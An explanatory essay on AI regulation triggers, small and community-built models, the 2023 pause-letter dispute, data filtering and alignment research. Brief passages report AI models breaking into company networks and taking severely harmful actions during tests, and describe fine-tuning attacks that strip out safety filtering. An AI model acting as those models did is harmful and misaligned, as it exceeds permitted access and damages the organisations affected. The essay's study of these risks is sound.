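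In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to an image from a shop's camera. In 2023, schoolchildren in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude pictures of more than twenty girls. In both cases the harm depended much more on what people used the system for than on how large it was.

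Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing SB 1047. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove at least as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue condition. SB 53 doesn't address his concern about small models, but its duties are much lighter, so he may have thought a narrow scope mattered less.

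Heim and Koessler accept that small models can be dangerous but think other laws should deal with them. Under their proposal, most AI rules wouldn't depend on compute. This is a good answer if those laws exist and work. The AI Act is a test case because it combines a compute threshold with bans on certain uses and strict duties for "high-risk" ones.

### Whether the AI Act covers these harms

The Act now deals most directly with sexual deepfakes. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The package's ban on "nudification" tools took effect on 2 December. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from supplying systems intended to make intimate images of people without their consent. It also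 covers systems that can predictably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, and the ban applies regardless of model size. The Act's duties for users generally don't extend to people acting privately, so in a case like Almendralejo the ban would apply mainly to the company behind the app.

The Act only partly covers face recognition so far. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with some exceptions. The Detroit police had compared a stored image with a database, which the Act generally treats as high-risk. Welfare scoring is also high-risk, because it affects access to essential services. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data for bias and allow for human oversight.

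Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics, employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Some systems already on the market will have a further grace period.

The stated reason for the delay is that companies had no technical standards to follow. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the European Parliament's research service updated that month. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says Brussels only gave itself more time.

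For sixteen months, the EU can enforce its rules for the largest models but not most of its rules for systems like Rotterdam's. Critics can fairly say that this puts large models first. But privacy and discrimination law still apply, and a lower compute threshold wouldn't have helped, because the delay came from the missing standards.

Rules about use can also become too broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that covered any AI decision with a "material impact" on access to services or jobs. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

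Rules for particular uses, such as hiring or welfare, cannot entirely replace thresholds. The Claude models that broke into real companies did so during tests by their developer and its partners, which such rules would be unlikely to cover. A law that applies to the developer can require it to report the incident and test more safely.

### Other triggers

| Trigger | When regulators can measure it | Main weakness |
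|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Becomes a worse guide to ability as methods improve |
| Capability tests | During or after training | Gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous skills |
| Research spending | Each year | Misses cheap but dangerous models from small companies |
| Revenue | Each year | Misses well-funded companies with little to sell |
| Number of users | After release | Comes too late for harm during development |

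Capability is a much closer proxy for danger than compute is. A law could apply, for instance, to any model that can break into a well-defended network without help. But someone would have to test every candidate model, and the results would depend on the tester's skill and budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a perverse incentive to avoid investigating their own models, since finding a dangerous skill would bring them under the law. Capability tests therefore work better as a second stage, after some other trigger has obliged the developer to test.

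Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute", which adjusts training compute to account for better methods. If a new method halves the compute needed, each operation counts double. This would correct the drift described above, but regulators would need to know how much compute each method saves. Researchers disagree widely about the overall rate of progress, so companies and regulators could keep disputing the figure.

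Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample law applies to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI. It would cover all the company's risky activities, including poor protection of technical secrets and the use of unreleased models inside the company. It also avoids disputes about how to count a training run, because the spending total includes the company's experiments, staff and other models.

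California and New York use revenue for a similar purpose, but revenue is a worse measure than spending of how advanced a developer's work is. A start-up could raise several billion dollars and train a frontier model before selling anything. A spending test would cover that start-up, but it would be exempt from most of SB 53's duties. Both tests would exempt a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, and this gap will matter more as the cost of a given capability falls.

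The number of users indicates how many people a failure could affect. It is useful for deciding which chatbots need extra checks for bias or false information, but it is a poor measure of the risk from a model that a few criminals could use to attack a power grid. Nobody knows how many people run an open-weight model.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example to cover the top few per cent of each year's models, together with a risk index that combines several measures. With an automatic threshold, legislators would not have to guess future trends. But it would measure a model's rank and not its danger. A model that can break into company networks in 2026 will still be able to in 2028, when newer models have pushed it out of the top group, so regulators would need to keep the old duties in place for models like that.

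Most of these proposals can be combined, and how a law combines them matters as much as which ones it includes. California applies most of its duties only when both compute and revenue are high, which protects small companies but exempts from those duties any model that fails either test. The EU applies its strictest duties to models that have high compute or that the Commission designates, so it can add a small model that turns out to be dangerous. An early version of New York's law would have covered smaller models if they were distilled and cost at least $5 million in compute, but legislators dropped that provision.

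A power to designate models is a better safeguard than a lower compute threshold against dangerous models trained with little compute, because it doesn't depend on guessing which technique will produce them. But it requires officials who can recognise such a model, and they may learn of it only after its release, by which time an open model's weights are already public.

Compute thresholds also need updating. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed which companies the law should cover as one of the choices California had to make.

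## Small, task-specific and community-built models

Critics of scale have long proposed small models as an alternative to building ever larger ones. The proposal often merges three separate choices: giving a model few parameters, building it for a single task, and leaving control of it to the people whose language or data it uses. Small models can also do harm, as in Rotterdam, where a tiny welfare model that did only one job gave some groups higher risk scores than others.

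Small, task-specific and community-built are separate properties of a model. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, although volunteers and academics built it. Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth as many, but Alibaba, a large company, designed it for general use. Rotterdam's model was small and narrow, but the city controlled it, not the welfare recipients. The three properties also address different objections. Fewer parameters and narrower tasks save energy and money, while community control affects consent and whose standards a model has to meet.

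### How developers make small models good

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) defines a small model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and responds fast enough for one user. In 2025 that covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Developers can improve small models by choosing the training text more carefully, because a small network has little capacity to spare for low-quality text. Microsoft trained Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, partly on web pages filtered for educational value and on text written by other models. Belcak et al. report that it matched models with 30 billion parameters on common-sense reasoning and programming, and ran about 15 times faster.

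They can also train for much longer than Hoffmann's twenty tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, Switzerland's publicly funded model, first trained on 15 trillion tokens. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* reports that version 1.5 added another 4 trillion, which brings the total to about 2,400 tokens per parameter. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of what this achieves:

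| | 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 8 billion parameters, 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from limited size | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Loss from limited training | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Longer training removes most of the loss caused by limited training data but does not reduce the loss caused by a model's limited size. For a model with 70 billion parameters, limited size would add only 0.08 to the loss. These figures are extrapolated well beyond the experiments behind the formula, but they show why developers of small models need other methods besides longer training.

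One of those is distillation, which trains a small model on the predictions of a large "teacher" model. The teacher can supply a probability for every possible next word, while ordinary text shows only the word that came next, so the small model learns more from each example. The Swiss team has also released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models. CSCS (2026), the national supercomputing centre, presents them as a demonstration of distillation and quantization. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, so 8 billion parameters that take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each take up only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits.

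Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a job. A popular technique, LoRA, freezes each large grid of parameters W and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product it adds:

new W = W + B × A

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets a developer fine-tune a model by training two small matrices for each weight matrix, which stays fixed. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16.8 million numbers. If the small matrices measure 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, the developer trains only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. According to "Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" (Belcak et al., 2025), fine-tuning a small model takes a few GPU-hours and 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

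Small models can perform very well on narrow tasks. *Small AI Models Can Outperform Much Larger Models* (Moore, 2026) describes how researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to choose which software tools an agent should use. All three beat Meta's much larger Llama 4 Maverick on a test that required choosing several tools. However, Maverick dates from April 2025, so the test did not compare them with the best models of late 2026.

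### Energy per request

In *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) measured how much energy general models use for tasks that specialised models could do. They chose ten common tasks and took eight of the most downloaded models for each from Hugging Face. On three of the tasks, they compared these with eight general models, four from Google's Flan-T5 family and four from BLOOMz, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each model handled 1,000 requests from each of three datasets per task, and the researchers repeated every run ten times on the same type of machine.

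| Task | Task-specific models (g CO₂e per 1,000 requests) | General models (g CO₂e per 1,000 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 0.32 (a BERT model) | 2.66 (Flan-T5-XL), 4.67 (BLOOMz-7B) |
| Finding the answer to a question in a passage | 0.70 (BERT-large) | 2.36 (Flan-T5-base), 2.34 (BLOOMz-560M) |
| Summarising | 4–10 | 20–30 |

BLOOMz-7B caused almost fifteen times the emissions of the specialised model for the same judgement. Size explains only part of such gaps. Flan-T5-base has 222 million parameters, about a third fewer than BERT-large, yet it emitted more than three times as much when answering questions. BERT-large only marks where the answer is in the passage, while Flan-T5-base writes it out, choosing each token from its whole vocabulary. Both kinds of model have to write when summarising, and Luccioni and colleagues attribute most of the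 difference on that task to size.

Within the BLOOMz family, a model with twelve times as many parameters used only twice as much energy per request. In these tests, choosing a specialised model often saved more energy than choosing a smaller one. But the general models were more accurate on average at classifying text, and the specialised ones varied widely in accuracy, so a buyer would have to check that a specialised model was accurate enough.

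The absolute figures are out of date. The researchers also sent requests one at a time and counted the power drawn by seven idle chips in the same machine, whereas a commercial service processes many requests together. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) cites measurements in which newer chips and software cut the energy per token of a model with roughly 70 billion parameters from 3–4 joules to 0.39. But small models benefit from these improvements too. The specialised text classifiers averaged about 0.002 watt-hours per request, less than a hundredth of the 0.24 that Google reports for a median Gemini prompt, although that prompt probably requires more than a label.

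Fine-tuning a separate model for each job also takes energy. Suppose fine-tuning one model takes 4 kilowatt-hours, about ten hours on one chip, and the model then saves 0.02 watt-hours per request. It would take 200,000 requests to save the energy used in fine-tuning. That makes sense for a search engine, but probably not for a small office with a few hundred letters to sort.

### Small models inside agents

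An AI agent may call a language model dozens of times to finish one task. *AgentFloor* (2026) points out that many of these calls are simple, such as a search, a lookup or a single form submission, yet companies commonly send all of them to a frontier model. Belcak's group argue that small models could handle most of these calls, because the agent's software breaks the job into narrow pieces and usually needs answers in one fixed format, which a small model can learn through fine-tuning. By their figures, a 7-billion-parameter model costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion parameters.

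"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" proposes that a company record its agent's calls, remove personal data, group similar calls and fine-tune a small model for each group. A large model would still do the difficult planning and open conversation. The researchers estimated that small models could handle 60%, 40% and 70% of the calls in three open-source agents. These figures are their judgements, since they didn't replace any calls.

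Belcak and colleagues work at Nvidia, which has commercial interests on both sides of the question. The company earns most of its money from data-centre chips, and large models need more of those. But it also sells graphics cards for personal computers, and the paper's examples include Nvidia's own small models and the software it offers for running them. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge one of the best counterarguments, which is that a large model serving everyone keeps its chips in use, while a specialised model may sit idle much of the day. They accept that "the jury is still out" on which is cheaper.

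Tests from 2026 support combining large and small models more than replacing large models entirely. In *Delegent*, Lin (2026) kept a frontier model in charge of every task but let it hand jobs such as running tests and searching documents to a 27-billion-parameter model. Spending on the frontier model fell by 67% for long coding tasks and 59% for searches, with no loss in performance. A 2-billion-parameter model, small enough for a laptop, cut coding costs by 66%. The almost identical coding savings suggest that the helper's ability matters less than sparing the frontier model routine work, since the frontier model rereads everything in its context at every step. The figures leave out the cost of running the helper, which Lin assumes will use hardware the user already owns.

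*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) followed the Nvidia group's procedure in a working home-automation system and moved some calls to smaller models without reducing the system's success rate. The best model varied by type of call, and a larger model wasn't always better. On calls that controlled a device, the small models' main problem was poor calibration, meaning their confidence didn't match how often they were right.

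Replacing the model that runs the whole task with a small one is riskier. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), switching an agent from a small model to a large one raised its success rate on 40 tasks by 26.7 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 14 to 39 points. The large model cost 2.7 cents more per task, or about 10 cents for each additional success. The large model is cheaper overall if a failure takes up even a minute of someone's time.

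Longer tasks favour the large model even more. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) cites research showing that small gains in accuracy on single steps greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish, as the p^k formula implies. If a user can recognise a failure and start again, then on average

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ p^k

Suppose a small model costs a tenth as much per attempt and gets 97% of steps right, while a large one gets 99.5% right. Counting one attempt by the large model as 1, the costs per success are:

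| Steps in the task | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.46 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 2.10 | 1.65 |

The small model is much cheaper at 50 steps but more expensive at 100, which is one reason the most capable models still have the advantage in open-ended work. On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded about twice as often as Claude Opus 5.5, the next model down in Anthropic's range. Many good small models also learned from large ones, so small models would probably improve more slowly if nobody trained large ones.

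Advocates of small models reply that most needs aren't open-ended. Luccioni and colleagues see no convincing evidence that well-defined tasks such as web search and navigation need general generative models. This is a strong argument that many requests don't need such models, but the energy saved by switching depends on how much energy those requests use. If simple requests made up 90% of the total but used only 10% of the energy, moving them all to small models would save at most 10%. Lin's results are encouraging because routine work accounted for most of the spending in those tests.

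### Masakhane's volunteer translators

Translation and transcription are also well-defined jobs, and speakers of neglected languages have built their own tools for both. Masakhane, a network of researchers and volunteers who work on African languages, grew to more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries within a year (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020, *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*). Anyone could join without formal training. Members voted on meeting agendas and chose which languages to work on. Tutorials showed beginners how to train a small Transformer on Google Colab, a service that runs code on Google's computers.

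The network published 46 translation systems, most of them from English into one of 39 African languages. Participants also created new text. A group of Nigerians translated their own writings, including undergraduate theses and personal religious stories, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to record phrases about clothing, songs and prayers.

The involvement of speakers also exposed a flaw in the usual way of measuring quality. Most of the systems had learned from JW300, a collection of religious texts translated for missionary work, and scored well on other sentences from the same collection. Eleven volunteers then corrected the systems' translations of a COVID-19 survey and some TED talks, 707 translations in ten days. The systems' BLEU scores for four of the languages were:

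| Language | Score on religious text | Score on the COVID-19 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 22.3 | 0.3 |
| Fon | 31.1 | 15.4 |
| Igbo | 34.9 | 11.9 |
| Yoruba | 38.6 | 85.9 |

Each survey score comes from comparing a translation with a corrected version of itself, which normally raises scores, so the drops are serious. The Dendi system was trained on fewer than 7,000 sentences and was useless outside religious text. A researcher who spoke none of these languages would have seen only the first column of scores.

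### A radio station's speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has archived Māori broadcasts since 1990. To build a speech recogniser, it needed recordings with matching text, so in 2018 it ran a campaign to collect them. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days to read over 200,000 phrases. They produced more than 300 hours of speech.

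Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, explain how the station has improved the recogniser since. It expanded the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000 and adopted a newer network design. The word error rate, which is

(wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

fell from 27% to 10%.

The station doesn't release a version because of that number alone. One new version had a lower error rate but split words such as *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which is meaningless. Speakers in the station's region pronounce "wh" as "h", and earlier versions had handled this correctly. The station's language specialists refused to release the new version. The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English had taught the model to write every "h" sound as "h". They added about 90 hours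 of speech with more regional variety and over 500 hours of artificial recordings that switch between languages, and the problem went away. The station was willing to release a version that confused two small grammatical words, *ko* and *kua*, because the result was still grammatical.

Te Hiku Media also controls who may use the recordings. Its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, allows only uses that benefit Māori people. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports that the licence covers all the station's partnerships with outside organisations. *Power to the People?* (2022) notes that the community had to take explicit steps to keep companies from getting the data.

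Masakhane's funding arm, the Masakhane African Languages Hub, by contrast requires the projects it funds to publish their data and models under open licences, according to fundsforNGOs, a site that lists grants. Open data helps other African researchers, but the largest companies can train on it too. Te Hiku's licence gives speakers much more control but makes the work harder for outsiders to check or build on.

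### InkubaLM and the shortage of text

The South African company Lelapa AI built InkubaLM for Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiZulu and isiXhosa. The model has 0.42 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 billion tokens, about a fifth of them English or French (Tonja, Dossou and colleagues, *InkubaLM*, 2024). Training took 16 days on eight chips, which would cost about $6,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 per chip-hour.

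Tonja's group call InkubaLM competitive with much larger models, but its scores support this only on some tasks. It did best of the seven models tested at judging sentiment in Swahili, and its translations into isiZulu scored 21 BLEU, far above the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. On translation from African languages into English, it averaged 6.8 and Llama 3 averaged 17.1. It scored 26.2 on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, and 33.5 on AfriXNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another and has three options. Guessing would give about 25 and 33. *Lugha-Llama* (2025), an outside study covering more languages, reported 32.9 for InkubaLM on AfriXNLI.

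The larger models were only modestly better on those two tests, so the problem wasn't just InkubaLM's size. Its builders had about six tokens per parameter, far short of the twenty that Hoffmann recommends, let alone the thousands that make other small models good. For African languages, a general model of this size may be less useful than a recogniser or translator built for one job. Lelapa AI decided how to build the model but no longer controls its use, because the company published the model and its data for anyone to use.

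### A public model at full scale

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) shows that a publicly funded project can document a much larger model. It describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that Swiss universities trained on a public supercomputer with up to 4,096 chips. Training the larger one took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, nearly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3 and somewhat below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

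The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it isn't English. The team excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even from older copies of the web. To keep the model from reciting its sources, the team left some tokens out of the loss calculation, so the model never learns a whole passage word for word. The team published the code, the intermediate versions of the model and the scripts that rebuild the training data.

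This provides much of the documentation that Bender's group asked for, but it falls well short of Te Hiku's kind of consent, because the team assumed that website owners who hadn't objected were willing. Speakers of the 1,811 languages also don't govern the model.

Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports four million downloads and at least 70 outside deployments of Apertus by September 2026. The 70-billion-parameter version was still well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at Artificialy, a company that uses Apertus, put the original release about two years behind the best American models. Part of the gap comes from training only on openly available text whose owners hadn't objected.

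Apertus does better on narrower jobs. The canton of Ticino is moving the translation of its official documents to the model, and EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* explains that Artificialy fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version for this work. The canton's migration office can now translate personal files without sending them to a commercial provider. It has a small, locally controlled model only because a public project had already paid for the expensive training.

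### Short grants and borrowed machines

Few communities have access to a national supercomputer. Masakhane's early members trained their models on Google's computers, partly with a Google grant. Lelapa AI trained InkubaLM on Google's cloud and thanks a Microsoft laboratory for the computing credits. Telkom University's *Maori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026), a copy of an IEEE Spectrum article, describes a Māori voice model whose developer wants three tribes to be its guardians. A local company has donated the computing to run the model, but only for a year.

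The largest recent programme has the same weakness. In 2026 Microsoft, the Gates Foundation, Google.org and the Masakhane hub chose 26 projects covering more than 50 African languages, according to Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Launches LINGUA Africa to Fund African Language AI* puts the grants at $50,000 to $250,000 each, plus Microsoft and Google cloud credits. The cash therefore totals at most $6.5 million, less than sixteen minutes of Amazon's capital spending for 2026. The credits also tie the projects to two of the companies whose dominance worries critics of scale.

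Te Hiku Media has had steadier support. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that New Zealand's government is funding the station's language platform, Papa Reo, for seven years. That gives Te Hiku time to keep correcting its recogniser and to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own.

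## What each reading asks of data work, compute governance and alignment research

Critics who object to the harm that large models already cause want developers to document their training text, limit their energy use and take responsibility for the results. People who fear what larger models will be able to do want governments to monitor the biggest training runs and researchers to find ways to control the models. In spring 2023, people from the two groups argued publicly about which set of demands should come first.

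### The pause letter and the reply

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, now more than 31,000, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to agree on safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The signatories also asked for tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research.

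Four of the "Stochastic Parrots" authors (Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell) replied to the letter calling for an AI pause on 31 March through DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They were more worried about companies that exploit workers and take data without permission, synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

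The four also objected that a pause implies speed is the only choice. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes them as writing that the race to larger models is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". A pause would slow development but leave the same companies to choose its direction.

The letter's first footnote had cited their paper to support a sentence about the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that citing people only meant claiming they endorsed that sentence. But the four clearly didn't endorse it, since they had argued that language models don't understand language.

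The Future of Life Institute answered other objections in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It accepted that AI was already causing discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage, and called present and future harms "not mutually exclusive challenges". Mitchell had complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody knew what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute suggested measuring this by training compute, as President Biden's executive order did seven months later.

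The two sides' proposals overlapped more than their tone suggested. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Tech Policy Press that a pause would be "fantastic" if it acknowledged existing harms and the protections that people had already proposed. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, co-wrote *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which argues that today's AI can make other existential risks worse. On that view, reducing present harm can also reduce extreme risk.

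Later in 2023, Gebru signed a statement by FAccT, the conference that published "Stochastic Parrots". The statement called on policymakers to use the tools researchers had already developed. Andrew Critch, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who work on AI safety, also signed it.

### Data: whom to include and what to remove

Both readings give developers a reason to choose their training text carefully. Bender and colleagues want them to budget for documentation, include people whom web text leaves out, and be accountable for what a model learned. People worried about dangerous abilities want developers to find and remove, before training, text that could help someone build a weapon. These aims can conflict, because a crude filter for dangerous text also removes harmless writing, as C4's word list did.

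In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford tested a more careful filter, meant to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens from either the full training text or a filtered version.

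The full filter works in two steps:

1. Software checks each document against a list of technical terms, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90% of the training documents pass at once because they contain at most one of the terms.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, reads the rest and decides which to remove.

The filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training set.

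The researchers tested the models on harmless facts that tend to go with dangerous knowledge. When they had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions they did somewhat better, but still worse than the unfiltered model. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

For an open-weight model, it matters more whether someone who downloads it can put the knowledge back. O'Brien's group compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on dangerous subjects.

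| What the attacker does | Filtered training text | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the model on ordinary text | Holds | Soon fails |
| Fine-tunes it on biology text for up to 10,000 steps | Largely holds | Fails much sooner |
| Puts a passage containing the answer in the prompt | Fails | Largely holds |
| Fine-tunes it and supplies the passage | Fails | Fails |

Using both defences together helped against several attacks, but not against the combination in the last row. The fine-tuning attack took only 17 hours on two chips, so computing costs would not deter anyone. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text might be harder to get, since the data and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make. An expense of that size might stop an amateur, but it would not stop a government.

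The models were also small, and the researchers didn't train them as assistants or aim to match the best models of their size. Answering questions about biology is only part of making a weapon, so the experiment doesn't show how much filtering would reduce the real danger. It also doesn't show whether filtering works as well on a frontier model, which can reason from what it has learned and search the web for the rest.

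Filtering may also only work for removing knowledge. Two other groups found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien's group suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost anywhere. If so, careful curation will reduce abusive output less than critics of scale might hope, although it can still keep illegal images and private details out of a dataset.

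The experiment depended on the kind of knowledge that Bender's group had said developers lacked. To remove a subject, a developer has to have the whole training set, know which documents cover the subject, and check what else the filter removes. O'Brien's group cite the audits by Dodge, Birhane and Thiel to explain why this is hard. That check matters because, in the last stage of training, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents, but the list and classifier together removed only 4.96%, so the classifier would have kept almost half of the documents that the list flagged.

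### Compute: the total or the largest run

Critics of scale are concerned about the resources that computation uses. Bender's group want researchers to report their energy use and to judge a model partly by the resources it took. They also cite a proposal for governments to build computing clouds that any researcher could use. People worried about capability treat computation mainly as a sign of what a model may be able to do, so they want governments to know about the largest training runs.

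A company could satisfy one demand and not the other. Suppose it trains a hundred models with 10²⁴ FLOP each, while a competitor trains one model with 10²⁶ FLOP. On similar hardware, both use about the same amount of energy, so a limit on footprint would affect them equally. But only the competitor's model would cross the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The pause would have had a similarly narrow effect on energy use. The Future of Life Institute explained that the pause didn't apply to systems already on the market, so companies could have kept answering any number of requests.

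The two readings are harder to reconcile on market power. The institute presented it as an advantage that the pause concerned only "a very small pool of actors". Five companies are easier to inspect than five hundred. Critics of scale see that small number as part of the problem and want public computing and smaller models to increase it. So far the two aims have rarely conflicted, because public projects such as Switzerland's Apertus have stayed below the systemic-risk threshold. They would conflict if a public cloud let many groups train models with dangerous skills.

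Measurement is easier to agree on, because both sides can use the same record of chip-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for V3. At 700 watts per chip and a power usage effectiveness of 1.1, that implies about 2,100 MWh of electricity. Multiplying the same hours by the chips' effective speed gives the training compute. Requiring companies to report chip-hours, chip type and location would therefore help both environmental and safety regulators.

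By 2026, calls for restraint also came from inside the industry. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models, including Anthropic's chief executive, had signed a letter on regulating the automation of AI development. Fortune (2026) found the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. Gebru told The Paper (澎湃新闻) in October that she supports leaving time for thorough testing, but distrusts talk of "slowing AI" because it rests on the assumption that giant models are the only path. She would rather see small organisations around the world build small models for particular tasks.

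### Systems with a defined job

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave the fullest argument for that preference in a 2024 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do almost any intellectual task. To test a product, engineers decide what it is for and under what conditions it has to work, then check whether it does. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, nobody can do this for an undefined system like AGI, so nobody can properly test it for safety. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, quotes their recommendation that researchers build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

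The paper also traces the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century eugenics through seven ideologies whose initials form "TESCREAL", including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that critiques like the paper's risk treating views of AGI as more uniform than they are. The argument about testing doesn't depend on this history or on the motives of the people building AGI.

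Engineers who study accidents have reached a similar conclusion. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests simpler models for many safety-critical uses. Some of the people most worried about advanced AI also favour narrow systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes limiting an AI agent's knowledge, by training it only on data for one task, and its actions, for example to driving a car. A separate AI without goals of its own could check whether the agent's proposed actions might cause harm.

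But a defined job doesn't make a system safe. In answering its critics, the Future of Life Institute cites a model built to design medicines, which researchers used in 2022 to design chemical weapons. Rotterdam's welfare model had an even narrower job, which helped journalists test it. That supports Gebru and Torres, but by then the city had used the model for years.

Their proposal also leaves open what to do about the general systems that more than a billion people already use. An incomplete test is still useful for these systems. The Zero Energy trial showed that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a hardened network, even though it couldn't show that the model was safe.

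### Whether alignment research helps anyone now

Critics of scale doubt that alignment research helps the people whom AI harms today, because the developer's intentions are often the problem. A company could still train a perfectly aligned model on writing it took without permission, and an employer could use the model to underpay workers. Gebru and Torres add that talk of existential risk lets companies call themselves safety organisations while releasing unsafe products.

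For people worried about capability, the need for this research grows with the models' abilities. A rough formula shows why:

expected harm = number of tasks × share that go wrong × damage per failure

If a new model does ten times as many tasks, and each failure can do ten times as much damage, the share of tasks that go wrong has to fall a hundredfold to keep the expected harm constant. When Anthropic re-created the Mythos 5 break-in, the newer Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions less often, but by less than a factor of three. The exercise was unusually likely to provoke such behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

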